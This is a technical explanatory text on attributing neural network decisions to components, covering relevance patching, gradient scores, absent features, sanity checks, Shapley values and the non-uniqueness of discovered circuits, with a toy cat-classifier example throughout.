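Relevance patching (RelP) adapts LRP to language models. Like attribution patching, it estimates what would happen to the output if a component's activation came from another input. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, define the score of a component as

(h′ − h) · ρ

where h is its activation on the original input, h′ is its activation on the other input, and ρ is a coefficient from LRP that replaces the gradient. As Li and Subramani describe it, the forward pass stays the same and only the backward pass changes.

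The changes apply where an ordinary gradient is misleading. Many language models use a smooth activation function called SiLU, which turns an input of −1 into −0.27. Its gradient there is only 0.07, which predicts that raising the input from −1 to 0 would add 0.07 to the output, but the actual increase is 0.27. RelP instead uses the output divided by the input, which is 0.27 and predicts this increase exactly.

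When a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, RelP makes a second change and halves each number's contribution. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives the full product, so without this change the two contributions would add up to twice the activation. RelP also treats the number by which a transformer divides the residual stream as a constant, because LRP can otherwise lose relevance at that step.

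Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on naming the right person, with 100 pairs of prompts in which the two names swapped places. They compared its scores with the measured effects of replacing activations in eight models. RelP improved most on attribution patching for the outputs of MLP blocks. In GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured effects, and RelP had 0.956. For attention outputs the gains were mostly smaller, and in GPT-2 Small attribution patching was slightly better, at 0.979 against 0.962. RelP was much less accurate in the largest model, Qwen2-7B, where its correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.62. The experiment measured the outputs of whole blocks, so it doesn't show how accurate RelP is for single neurons.

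In a second experiment, Jafari and colleagues used RelP to find circuits of SAE features for subject-verb agreement in a small model. The circuits were about as faithful as those they found with integrated gradients. RelP needed two forward passes and one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten steps.

RelP therefore makes a low-compute score much more accurate, but it still approximates the effect of replacing one component at a time. If an experimenter puts lorry activations into the cat network's run on a cat, RelP scores a, b and c at 0, 0 and 0. Each score is exactly right, because replacing any one of the three changes nothing, but replacing all of them lowers the cat score by 2. In the other direction, when cat activations go into a run on a lorry, the scores are 2, 2 and 0. Each is again right, but they add up to 4, twice the real difference. No improvement in accuracy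 can fix this, because the individual effects don't sum to the combined effect.

To use RelP, researchers must choose suitable rules for each architecture and have a second input to compare with. Jafari and colleagues have not yet extended it to free-form text, where there may be no obvious second input.

### When large gradients mislead

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, tested a cruder gradient score on networks small enough to ablate every component. Each was a four-layer transformer with four attention heads and one MLP block per layer, for 20 components in total. Ye trained the networks to either reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on lists of eight to eleven.

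The score was the size of the loss gradient for a component's weights, averaged over many lists and adjusted for the number of weights. It measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights and is a common guide for pruning. Ye compared the ranking of components by this score with their ranking by how much accuracy fell when a component's output was replaced by its average. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 for reversal and 0.27 for sorting, and it was −0.18 in one of the ten sorting networks. Zero ablation gave similar results.

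Ye calls a component a "Gradient Bloat" if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation. In the sorting networks, removing these components one at a time reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them together reduced it by 43.8 points. In one network, removing them individually slightly improved accuracy on average, but removing them together reduced it from 73% to zero.

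The joint loss is probably about four times the sum of the individual losses, which is strong evidence of redundancy. Ye describes it as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure compares it with the average individual loss. The sorting networks had an average of 3.5 overrated attention heads each, so the individual losses probably add up to about 11 points.

The overrated components had large gradients and small individual effects, but removing them as a group usually did serious damage. For these components, ablating one at a time was arguably more misleading than the gradient. The evidence against the gradient is clearer in the reversal networks, where removing the two most underrated components caused a drop of 36.4 points, compared with 10.1 for the two most overrated. This may be partly because gradients were larger in earlier layers, regardless of what the components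 there were doing.

These results come from toy models and concern attention heads and MLP blocks, not individual neurons. They also don't cover activation times gradient, which can be close to zero for the kind of redundant component that Ye's score ranked highly.

### Inhibition and absent features

A network can answer "cat" partly because something is missing from the picture. Suppose the cat network has a fourth neuron, d, which outputs 1 when it detects a dog's snout and lowers the cat score by 2:

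s = 2·min(a + b, 1) + c − 2d

On a picture of a cat, d is 0, so its activation times its gradient is 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also assigns it 0, because d does not change along the path. But if the picture also contained a snout, the score would fall from 3 to 1 and the network would no longer output "cat".

*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in image networks. It says that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the picture lowers the neuron's activation. Standard attribution can reveal inhibition only by things present in the picture, and a picture of a cat usually contains nothing that counts against "cat". Many methods also discard the sign of a score, so they hide even the inhibition they could detect.

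To show that the problem arises in practice, Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to tell whether an image contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" received positive input from red and blue pixels and negative input from green ones. For an image without green, integrated gradients highlighted the red and blue pixels, which did not help distinguish the two classes.

Their remedy is to compute the scores for one class on pictures of other classes. For the cat network, this means computing each neuron's contribution to the cat score on a picture of a dog, where neuron d is 1 and receives −2. Using a dog as the baseline for the cat picture gives the same information. Neuron d then falls from 1 to 0 along the path and receives +2, which correctly credits the absence of a snout.

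Networks trained on ImageNet seem to make wide use of the absence of features. For each channel near the end of the network, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated it most strongly and pasted a small patch, selected to suppress that channel, into a random corner of each image. In ResNet-50, the average activation dropped from 0.18 to 0.03, while random patches reduced it only to 0.16. In the examples they inspected, features of similar breeds often suppressed a channel that responded to one breed of dog.

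Overlooking these effects can leave a bias in place. Hesse and colleagues trained a network to classify skin lesions on data in which every benign picture contained a coloured patch and no malignant one did. They then penalised the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. The network still treated the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy, and it recognised only 17% of malignant lesions in pictures with patches. Penalising both uses of the patch raised this to 43%. On pictures without patches, average accuracy rose from 77% to 81%, the same as a network trained on unbiased data.

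The remedy requires attributions on many more pictures, and the computation grows with the number of classes. Noise can also produce negative scores, so Hesse and colleagues recommend confirming them by looking for the inputs that suppress a neuron most strongly.

### Checks against random networks

An attribution method produces a ranking even for a network that has learned nothing, so one way to check a method is to apply it to a network with random weights. The best-known version of this check tests pixel heatmaps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and compared the heatmaps before and after. If a method explains what the network has learned, its heatmap should change when the learned weights are replaced.

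Some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, produced much the same maps for random weights as for trained ones. By contrast, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that methods that leave the gradients unmodified did respond to random weights. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also describes a second test, which compares a normal network with one trained on shuffled labels.

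The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images, because its maps highlighted the right object for the trained network and looked different for a random network. Failing the original test is therefore a reason to doubt a method, but not proof that it is useless.

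*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for extending such checks to every kind of explanation. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis did not correct for the large number of regions tested.

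The proposed test for neural networks begins with a measure T of how good an explanation is. For attribution scores, T could be their correlation with the effects of real interventions. The researcher applies the same method to B randomised copies of the network and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies whose T is at least as high) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test need not take much compute.

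The paper applies the test to probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. Probes on the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT, so the comparison with chance had made the trained network look more informative than it was. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random versions.

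Passing the test is only weak evidence that an attribution score is good. Activation times gradient could easily pass because its scores depend on the trained weights, but it would still give 0, 0 and 1 for the cat network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats redundancy as a separate problem, and its main remedy is to test the network with a richer set of interventions.

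## Shapley values: sharing credit over all subsets of neurons

Activation times gradient gives a and b no credit for recognising a cat because each still has the other as a backup. One remedy is to use Shapley values, which measure what a neuron adds in every possible partial network, including those where its backup is off. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to share the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the neurons are the players, and the winnings are whatever we want to explain, such as a class score.

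To calculate the values for the cat network, we set all three neurons to zero and then switch them on one at a time, noting how much each adds to the cat score. What a neuron adds depends on which others are already on, so we do this for all six orders and average each neuron's contributions.

| Order | a adds | b adds | c adds | Neuron that turns the answer to "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 0 | 1 | a |
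| a, c, b | 2 | 0 | 1 | a |
| b, a, c | 0 | 2 | 1 | b |
| b, c, a | 0 | 2 | 1 | b |
| c, a, b | 2 | 0 | 1 | a |
| c, b, a | 0 | 2 | 1 | b |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 | a and b, half the time each |

Each neuron therefore has a Shapley value of 1 for the cat score, the same as its integrated gradient with a baseline of zero.

With more neurons, it is easier to go through groups than orders. Let v(S) be the score when only the neurons in group S are on, and let n be the total number of neurons. The Shapley value of neuron i is

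φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the neurons in S come before i. For neuron a, the possible groups are no neurons, b, c, and both b and c. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and a adds 2, 0, 2 and 0, which gives 2/3 + 1/3 = 1.

### Four conditions that fix the shares

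Shapley values are appealing because they are the only way to share credit that meets four conditions. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies them to the units of neural networks and cites the same four conditions.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total change in the result, as integrated gradients do.
- Symmetry: two neurons that always add the same amount get the same share.
- Dummy: a neuron that never adds anything gets nothing.
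- Additivity: if we add two measures together, each neuron's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two measures.

The proof splits the result into simple pieces, each of which appears only when every neuron in some group is on. The cat score has four pieces: 2 if a is on, 2 if b is on, 1 if c is on, and −2 if a and b are both on. Under the first three conditions, the neurons that a piece needs must share it equally. By additivity, a gets 2 from its own piece and −1 from the piece it shares with b.

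Additivity is the hardest condition to justify. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that dropping it allows other methods, including one that gives nothing to neurons that never contribute and splits the total equally among the rest. If one neuron always adds 5 to a score and another always adds 1, this method gives each of them 3, which is a poor description. So additivity is useful when contributions simply add up, but Kumar and colleagues argue that it has no such justification when neurons interact.

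### The same network, different shares

The last column of the table is about the network's answer rather than its score. If v is 1 when the network answers "cat" and 0 otherwise, a and b each have a Shapley value of 1/2 and c has a value of 0. Both these values and the ones for the score are exact, though they explain different outputs.

Raising the threshold to 2.5 changes the shares again, though it changes no answers on real pictures. The network then answers "cat" only when c and at least one of a and b are on. Neuron c completes this requirement in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3, while a and b get 1/6 each.

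The shares also depend on how many copies of a neuron there are. Suppose we keep the threshold at 2.5 and replace a and b with a single neuron that does the same job. That neuron and c would each get 1/2. Splitting the single neuron into two copies raises c's share to 2/3, although c and the scores are the same as before. Kumar and colleagues describe the same problem for input features, where adding a duplicate of one feature can change the share of another.

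The result also depends on what "off" means. If one picture in ten shows a cat and we replace neurons with their averages instead of zero, the cat score starts at 1.4, and the shares are 0.8 for a, 0.8 for b and 0 for c.

### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou's method, Neuron Shapley, estimates Shapley values for the filters of whole image networks. Their main example was Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters before its final layer. The number of possible groups of filters has more than 5,000 digits, so nobody can calculate the values exactly.

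Instead, they sampled random orders of the filters. Starting with the intact network, they silenced one filter after another by fixing its output at its average value, and recorded how much accuracy changed each time. A filter's average effect over many random orders estimates its Shapley value.

They saved time by stopping each run once accuracy fell below a threshold and counting the remaining filters as contributing nothing in that run. Silencing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random ruins its accuracy, so stopping early skips about nine-tenths of the work.

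The algorithm also reduces sampling by keeping a range of plausible values for each filter and continuing to sample only those whose range includes the hundredth-highest value. A filter that is clearly in or out of the top 100 needs no more samples. In tests on SqueezeNet, a smaller network, this reduced the number of samples by about 91% and produced nearly the same ranking. Even with these shortcuts, the calculation for Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines.

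Silencing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values cut Inception-v3's accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%. Silencing 20 cut it to 8%, and silencing 30 cut it to chance level. Silencing 20 random filters did not change accuracy.

Ghorbani and Zou compared their ranking with conductance, which took almost as long to compute (19 hours). One test used adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to a picture to force a wrong answer. They silenced the filters that contributed most to the attacks' success, then checked how well the network still recognised normal pictures.

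| Test | Neuron Shapley | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters to silence before Inception-v3 is guessing | 30 | about 60 |
| Accuracy on carousels without the top 10 filters for that class | 20% | 64% |
| Accuracy on carousels without the top 20 | 8% | 40% |
| Accuracy on a balanced set of faces after repair (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy on normal pictures after blocking the attacks (74% before) | 67% | 53.2% |

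For individual classes, such as zebras and dumbbells, Neuron Shapley was generally better than three other ranking methods at finding filters whose removal made the network miss the class. The other methods ranked filters by the size of their weights, the strength of their responses, and the damage from silencing each one alone.

This is good evidence that the method finds groups of filters that the network needs, but weaker evidence about why the network gives a particular answer. Many of the top 100 filters are in early layers, where the most important ones respond to simple features such as white areas or vertical stripes, and nearly everything the network recognises may depend on them. The experiment also doesn't show that the 30 filters are the only group whose removal would ruin the network.

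The values also depend on the task. The rankings for normal accuracy and for vulnerability to attacks had a correlation of only 0.3.

### Networks with most of their neurons missing

The Shapley formula gives every subset size the same total weight. About nine-tenths of the weight therefore goes to networks that have lost more than a tenth of their neurons, and Inception-v3 no longer works after losing that many. It is unclear why a filter's effect in a broken network should help explain what it does in a working one.

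Kumar and colleagues raise a similar objection to Shapley values for input features, because computing them often requires testing a model on feature combinations that never occur in real data. They cite a demonstration in which a model discriminated on real inputs but behaved differently on these artificial combinations, so its Shapley values made it look fair. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that some groups of features should not count.

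In Neuron Shapley, the broken networks mostly add zeros to the average, because their accuracy has little further to fall. This makes the method much worse at detecting backups than the cat network suggests. If Inception-v3 worked normally until 9% of its filters were turned off and then failed completely, a filter with no backup could earn credit in 9% of orders. If two filters backed each other up, each would earn credit only when both were among the first 9% turned off and it was the second of the two. This would happen in about 0.4% of orders, so each would get less than a twentieth of the credit of a filter with no backup. In the cat network, a and b each get half because nothing else fails first.

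A real network fails more gradually, so these figures are rough. Still, a low Neuron Shapley value is only weak evidence that a filter has no role.

### A dataset and a single picture

Neuron Shapley usually measures accuracy over many pictures. Shapley values are additive, so a neuron's value for a whole dataset is the average of its values for the individual pictures. This average can be as misleading about any one picture as an average ablation effect.

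In theory, we can calculate Shapley values for one picture, as we did for the cat, but repeating the calculation for every decision we want to explain takes too much computation. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, developed a related method, COAR, that scores filters for individual pictures. For each picture, they silenced a random 5% of the 22,720 filters in ResNet-50 and measured the margin between the correct class and its closest rival. They repeated this 100,000 times, then found the filter scores that, when added together, best predicted the margins.

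The scores also predicted margins fairly well for new random groups of the same size, with a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and actual margins. Adding up the effects of silencing filters one at a time gave a correlation of only 0.34. The scores also helped correct mistakes. For one picture, silencing three filters changed the answer from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen" without affecting the network's average margin.

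COAR's scores are not Shapley values, because they come only from networks with 95% of their filters intact. This avoids badly broken networks but gives backup neurons little credit. If each neuron in the cat network had a 5% chance of being off, b would rarely be off when a was, so a and b would score only 0.1 each while c scored 1. An investigator has to choose between testing only networks close to the working one and giving backups a substantial share of the credit.

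### Substitutes and partners

Equal shares do not reveal how two neurons work together. In the cat network, a and b are substitutes, since either one can add 2 to the score. Now suppose they were partners, so that the network added 2 only when both were on:

s = 2·max(a + b − 1, 0) + c

Neurons a, b and c would again each have a Shapley value of 1. But silencing a alone would now change the answer, whereas in the original network it has no effect.

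An interaction index measures this difference. For two neurons i and j and a group S that contains neither, it starts with

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

This is what the two neurons add jointly minus what they add separately. The Shapley interaction index averages this difference over all groups S. A positive index means the neurons complement each other, and a negative index means they are redundant (*TN-SHAP-G*, 2026). For a and b, the index is −2 in the original network and +2 in the version where they are partners. For a and c, it is 0 in both.

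The two networks give identical scores for every real picture because a and b always fire together. Their scores differ only when one neuron is on without the other. To tell whether the neurons are substitutes or partners, we must therefore either examine the weights or create such artificial states, even though these can mislead.

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that the four conditions no longer determine a single index when extended to interactions. The Shapley interaction index fails efficiency because the individual values already add up to the whole score before we include any interactions.

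*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) restores efficiency by giving each neuron only what it adds when all others are off. For the cat network, this gives 2 to a, 2 to b, 1 to c and −2 to the pair a and b, for a total of 3. Faith-Shap chooses the numbers that best reproduce v for all groups, and here it gives the same result. But if we add a third copy of a, the interaction between any two copies is −4/3 under Shapley Taylor and −1 under Faith-Shap.

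The larger problem is the amount of computation, since Inception-v3 has about 148 million pairs of filters and 850 billion groups of three. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *ProxySPEX* that methods that list every possible interaction become impractical beyond about 20 players. Their method tests random groups, trains a set of decision trees to predict the results, and extracts the strongest interactions from the trees. It is efficient only if a few interactions dominate and interactions among many players usually come with interactions among smaller groups of the same players.

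Another shortcut uses second derivatives, which give the rate at which one neuron's gradient changes with another's activation. Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025), in *Hedonic Neurons*, used it to find groups of MLP neurons in language models that rate how well a document matches a search. This shortcut would miss the interaction between a and b, because the score is flat when both are on, which makes the second derivative 0. The full formula they approximate also has the opposite sign to the Shapley interaction index, so it gives +2 for a and b, which Chowdhury and colleagues would interpret as cooperation even though the two neurons are copies.

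Whether interactions are worth computing depends on the purpose. Butler and colleagues used them to decide which attention heads to keep in three-layer sections of Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered history questions more accurately than when they chose heads by individual scores alone. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that individual scores were enough to find heads important for mathematics. Individual scores from 300 test runs over all 1,024 heads did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500 runs over 96 heads, although ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its usual number of runs. Finding a few very important heads is easier than choosing many to remove together, since some of those may be backups for each other.

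## Pathways and circuits: why the answer is often not unique

Shapley values and gradients give every neuron a number, but an explanation of a decision usually names a group of neurons. One way to find a group is to search for the smallest subnetwork that still gives the same answer when everything else is ablated. The cat network has two such subnetworks, a alone and b alone. They are equally small and share no neurons, so neither is a better explanation than the other.

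### Pruning a network for one picture

Pruning normally removes the parts a network doesn't need across a whole dataset, but it can also be done for a single picture. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, hoped that this would remove distractions and produce better heatmaps. Their method, PruneGrad, removes the neurons that contribute least to the output for that picture, then uses the gradient of the remaining network to highlight pixels. Counting each position in a filter's map as a separate neuron, they found that they could remove about half the neurons without changing the output. In ResNet-50 they removed about 70%, which changed the output by 15% on average. The heatmaps did better than those of other gradient methods in several tests, including one that retrains the network after deleting the highlighted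 pixels.

The ideal version of PruneGrad would compare every possible group of neurons and keep the one that best preserves the output. There are far too many groups to compare, so Khakzar and colleagues treated each neuron's effect as independent of the others and estimated it by activation times gradient. In the cat network, the scores for a, b and c are 0, 0 and 1, so PruneGrad would discard a and b and keep c.

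The ideal version has a problem too. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by the same six researchers, showed that a small pathway can preserve a network's output without encoding the features of the picture that mattered. This happens because silencing an active neuron can switch on a "dead" one, the paper's term for a neuron that outputs zero for the picture. For example, in the cat network with the extra neuron r = ReLU(1 − a − b), r is 0 on a cat but rises to 1 if we silence a and b. There r lowers the cat score, but in a large network some of the newly active neurons will raise it. A search based only on the output may keep those neurons and discard the ones that responded to the cat.

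To show how far this can go, Khakzar and colleagues deliberately built a pathological algorithm:

1. Score every neuron by the size of its activation times its gradient.
2. Silence the lowest-scoring neurons, but spare any whose activation is zero.
3. Recalculate the scores and repeat until only the desired number of neurons remains.

Without the exception in the second step, the algorithm would remove the dead neurons first, because their scores are zero. Khakzar and colleagues ran it on VGG-16, an image network, with 1,000 ImageNet pictures, keeping 10% of the neurons. About 69% of those had been dead in the original network.

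Nobody would choose this algorithm in practice, but an existing method, distillation guided routing, had a milder form of the same problem. It gives each neuron an adjustable gate and penalises open gates. When every gate started at 1, about 8% of the selected neurons had originally been dead. When the gates started at random values, the pathways were much further from the originally active neurons, so the explanation depended on how the gates were initialised.

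Khakzar and colleagues also generated the image that would most strongly activate the output through each pathway. For a photograph of figs, most pathways found by pruning produced something like noise, while pathways made of the neurons with the largest contributions produced images of figs, even with only 2% of the neurons.

They therefore recommend selecting neurons by contribution, measured by either activation times gradient or integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. A dead neuron scores zero on both, so it cannot enter the pathway. PruneGrad already ranked neurons by activation times gradient, so the later criticism applies more to its stated goal than to its shortcut.

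Selecting neurons by contribution excludes artificial pathways but does not determine which real pathway to choose. In the cat network, activation times gradient still selects c, and integrated gradients give a three-way tie. The recommendation also assumes that an inactive neuron contributes nothing, but in the earlier example the network answered "cat" partly because the dog neuron was inactive.

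### Different groups that change the same answer

Another way to find a group is to look for neurons whose replacement changes the answer. In an example from Cammarata's essay, a language model answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King* but switches to "Simba" when 18 neurons are missing. Yavuz asked how many neurons such a change requires and whether other neurons could produce it.

Yavuz's second experiment used 20 two-step questions and three small language models. One question asks who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. A model has to get from the film to Simba, then to Scar. For each question that a model could answer, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. In each test, the neurons in the subset were given their activations from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In this example, the answer counted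 as changed if the model then scored "Simba" above "Scar". Two subsets are disjoint if they have no neuron in common.

| Model | Questions tested | Answer changed by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that changed it | Questions with disjoint subsets that each changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 6 neurons (median 4) | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 8 neurons (median 2) | 7 of 10 |
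| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1 to 7 neurons (median 2) | 7 of 8 |

Replacing 12 random neurons in the same way never changed an answer, so the selected groups matter. But a smaller group was always enough to change the answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two separate parts of the group of 12 could each change it alone.

Disjoint subsets were more common when the model's confidence was low. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original margin between the two answers was below 4, and in 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz calls this finding exploratory, because the cut-off of 4 came from one model's results, and questions with small margins may differ in other ways.

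The cat network shows why such a pattern is plausible. Raising its threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 cuts the margin from 1.5 to 0.5. Removing c alone then changes the answer, as removing a and b together already did, so there are now two such groups with no neurons in common.

The experiment can prove that alternatives exist, but it can't rule them out. Yavuz searched only among 12 neurons, chosen mostly for their individual effects, so the confident cases may have alternatives elsewhere in the model. There is also some doubt about what the groups do. When Yavuz took the replacement activations from an unrelated two-step question, the margin still fell by a median of 85% to 92%, so part of the effect comes from disrupting "Scar" rather than from supplying "Simba".

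### Nearly separate subnetworks for one task

Subnetworks that can do a whole task alone are harder to find, because everything outside them is switched off. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for several of them in GPT-2, using the task from Wang and colleagues' study in which the model must name the right person. They chose among the model's roughly 32,500 edges, the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, using a training procedure. It rewarded correct answers and small subnetworks, and required the model to fail when only the discarded edges were on. After finding one subnetwork, they ran the procedure again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

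The two subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each produced the correct name every time with all other edges set to zero. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Chen and colleagues then repeated the search to obtain 20 subnetworks, which averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20.

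The 20 subnetworks differ in most of their edges, but they are not entirely separate ways of doing the task, because they all share 11 edges. Twenty random sets of that size would almost certainly have no edge in common. With only the 11 shared edges, the model could still output the right person's name more than 90% of the time.

Chen and colleagues reduced this part to three edges: from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to one attention head, and from that head to the output. Using these three edges alone gave 86.7% accuracy. As with a and b, removing any one of them from the intact model had little effect, lowering accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but removing any two cut it to about 31%.

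Whether every solution needs the three edges depends on whether we count naming the right person as one task or two. With all the sentences together, searches that could not use these edges never reached 80% accuracy. But when Chen and colleagues split the sentences into two types by the order of the names, they found a small, accurate subnetwork for each type that used none of the three edges.

The three-edge subnetwork may also be doing something simpler than the full model. Its edges supply the content that the attention head passes on, but not the signals that determine which words the head attends to. In these sentences, the wrong name appears twice and the right name once, so the subnetwork could perform well just by lowering the score of any name that occurs twice. If so, it resembles the pathways that Khakzar and colleagues criticised, because it gives the right answer without showing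 how the full model reached it.

A network can have many sufficient subnetworks even without backups. Suppose 30 neurons each add 0.1 to a score, and the network answers "cat" if the total is at least 1. Any 10 of them are enough, so there are about 30 million sufficient groups of 10, and up to three of these groups can have no neurons in common. Chen and colleagues prove a more general result. If the contributions roughly add up and the decision has some margin, the number of possible subnetworks grows so quickly with model size that some very different ones must produce nearly the same total. These subnetworks are all active in the normal model, whereas a backup takes over only after damage.

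A more demanding test also leaves fewer alternative circuits. Chen and colleagues used another search method, edge pruning, and compared circuits from runs that differed only in their random starting values. When the circuits had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every word, the two least similar ones shared 34% of their combined edges, so even this test left more than one candidate. When the circuits only had to choose correctly between the two names, that figure fell to 6%.

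### Whether tests can identify one explanation

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would narrow it down to a single value. Méloux and several colleagues asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. Their argument, which both Yavuz and Chen and colleagues build on, runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation states which algorithm a network carries out and which parts of the network carry it out.
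2. Researchers accept an explanation if it passes certain tests, such as reproducing the network's outputs.
3. If each behaviour has a single explanation, good tests should eliminate every other candidate.
4. In small networks trained on toy tasks, where researchers can list every candidate, several circuits reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit can fit several algorithms.
5. Passing the tests therefore does not show that an explanation is the only one.

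Both kinds of ambiguity occur in the cat network. Circuits a and b give the same answers. The rules "answer cat if either is on" and "answer cat if both are on" also agree on every real picture, as with the substitutes and partners in the previous section.

At least for circuits, the results from GPT-2 and Yavuz's three models weaken the objection that toy networks are a poor guide to large ones, which learn from far more data. Better tests sometimes help. For example, silencing *a* shows that "either" is right and "both" is wrong. But no test of this kind could favour *a* over *b*, because the network treats them identically.

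A more fundamental reply is that an explanation need not be unique to be true. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions the common assumption that every network has "One True Decomposition" into parts. It describes explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several overlapping models, each suited to a different purpose. On this view, "a is enough for the answer" and "b is enough for the answer" are both correct and complement each other. They would conflict only if one included the further claim that nothing else is enough.

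The reply works for a and b, but it cannot reconcile "either" with "both", since they imply opposite results when a is off. It is also of little help to someone who wants to stop a behaviour by silencing a circuit. That person needs to know whether another circuit would produce the same behaviour, and the repair could fail if a true explanation leaves that circuit out.

### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

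If there are several circuits, listing them all by checking every subset of neurons is practical only when there are few neurons. Yavuz could do so for 12 neurons, but the number of subsets doubles with each additional neuron, and 50 neurons have more than 10¹⁵ subsets.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether an algorithm could avoid checking so many subsets. They considered networks made of ordinary layers of neurons, like the MLP blocks in a transformer, with all neurons outside the circuit set to zero. For a single input, deciding whether a sufficient circuit exists within a given size limit is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is therefore easy to check, but no algorithm can find one quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most experts doubt. If the circuit has to work for every possible input,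 the problem is probably harder still.

Finding the smallest sufficient circuit is hard in general even for shallow networks, and no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size. Finding the smallest group of neurons whose ablation changes the answer is just as hard. Counting the sufficient circuits is also intractable, so researchers who have found one usually can't calculate how many others there are.

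Adolfi and colleagues show that even if we settle for a minimal circuit, finding one within a size limit is still NP-complete. A minimal circuit stops working if we remove any part of it, although a smaller one may exist elsewhere. For example, if one neuron adds 1 to a score that has to reach 1, and ten others add 0.1 each, the single neuron and the group of ten are both minimal.

What a computer can find quickly is a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which is sufficient and contains at least one neuron that it can't do without. One way is to silence the neurons one after another until the answer changes. The neurons that were on just before the change form the circuit, and the last one silenced is the one it needs. In the cat network, the result depends on the order:

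| Order of silencing | Neuron that changes the answer | Circuit found |
|---|---|---|
| c, a, b | b | b |
| c, b, a | a | a |
| a, b, c | b | b and c |
| b, a, c | a | a and c |

The last two circuits include c, although they would work without it.

Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a well-known automated method, ACDC, succeeds mainly at finding circuits of this kind. ACDC works backwards from a model's output, removing each edge whose removal has little effect. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which it visited the attention heads within each layer. On the name task, the resulting circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in every run.

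Faster methods rank edges by their individual scores and keep the best, which can lose parts that matter only in combination. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) found that ranking alone missed several heads in GPT-2 that stop the name movers from selecting the wrong name. Using the ranking to make a generous shortlist, then pruning the shortlist more carefully, preserved these heads and took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for pruning the whole model. Gu and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing their results with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. If a task has many valid circuits, this comparison penalises a method for finding a different valid one.

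Formal criteria don't remove the ambiguity either. Niels and Iván's *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives examples of circuits that pass Wang and colleagues' tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality but contain smaller circuits that also pass all three.

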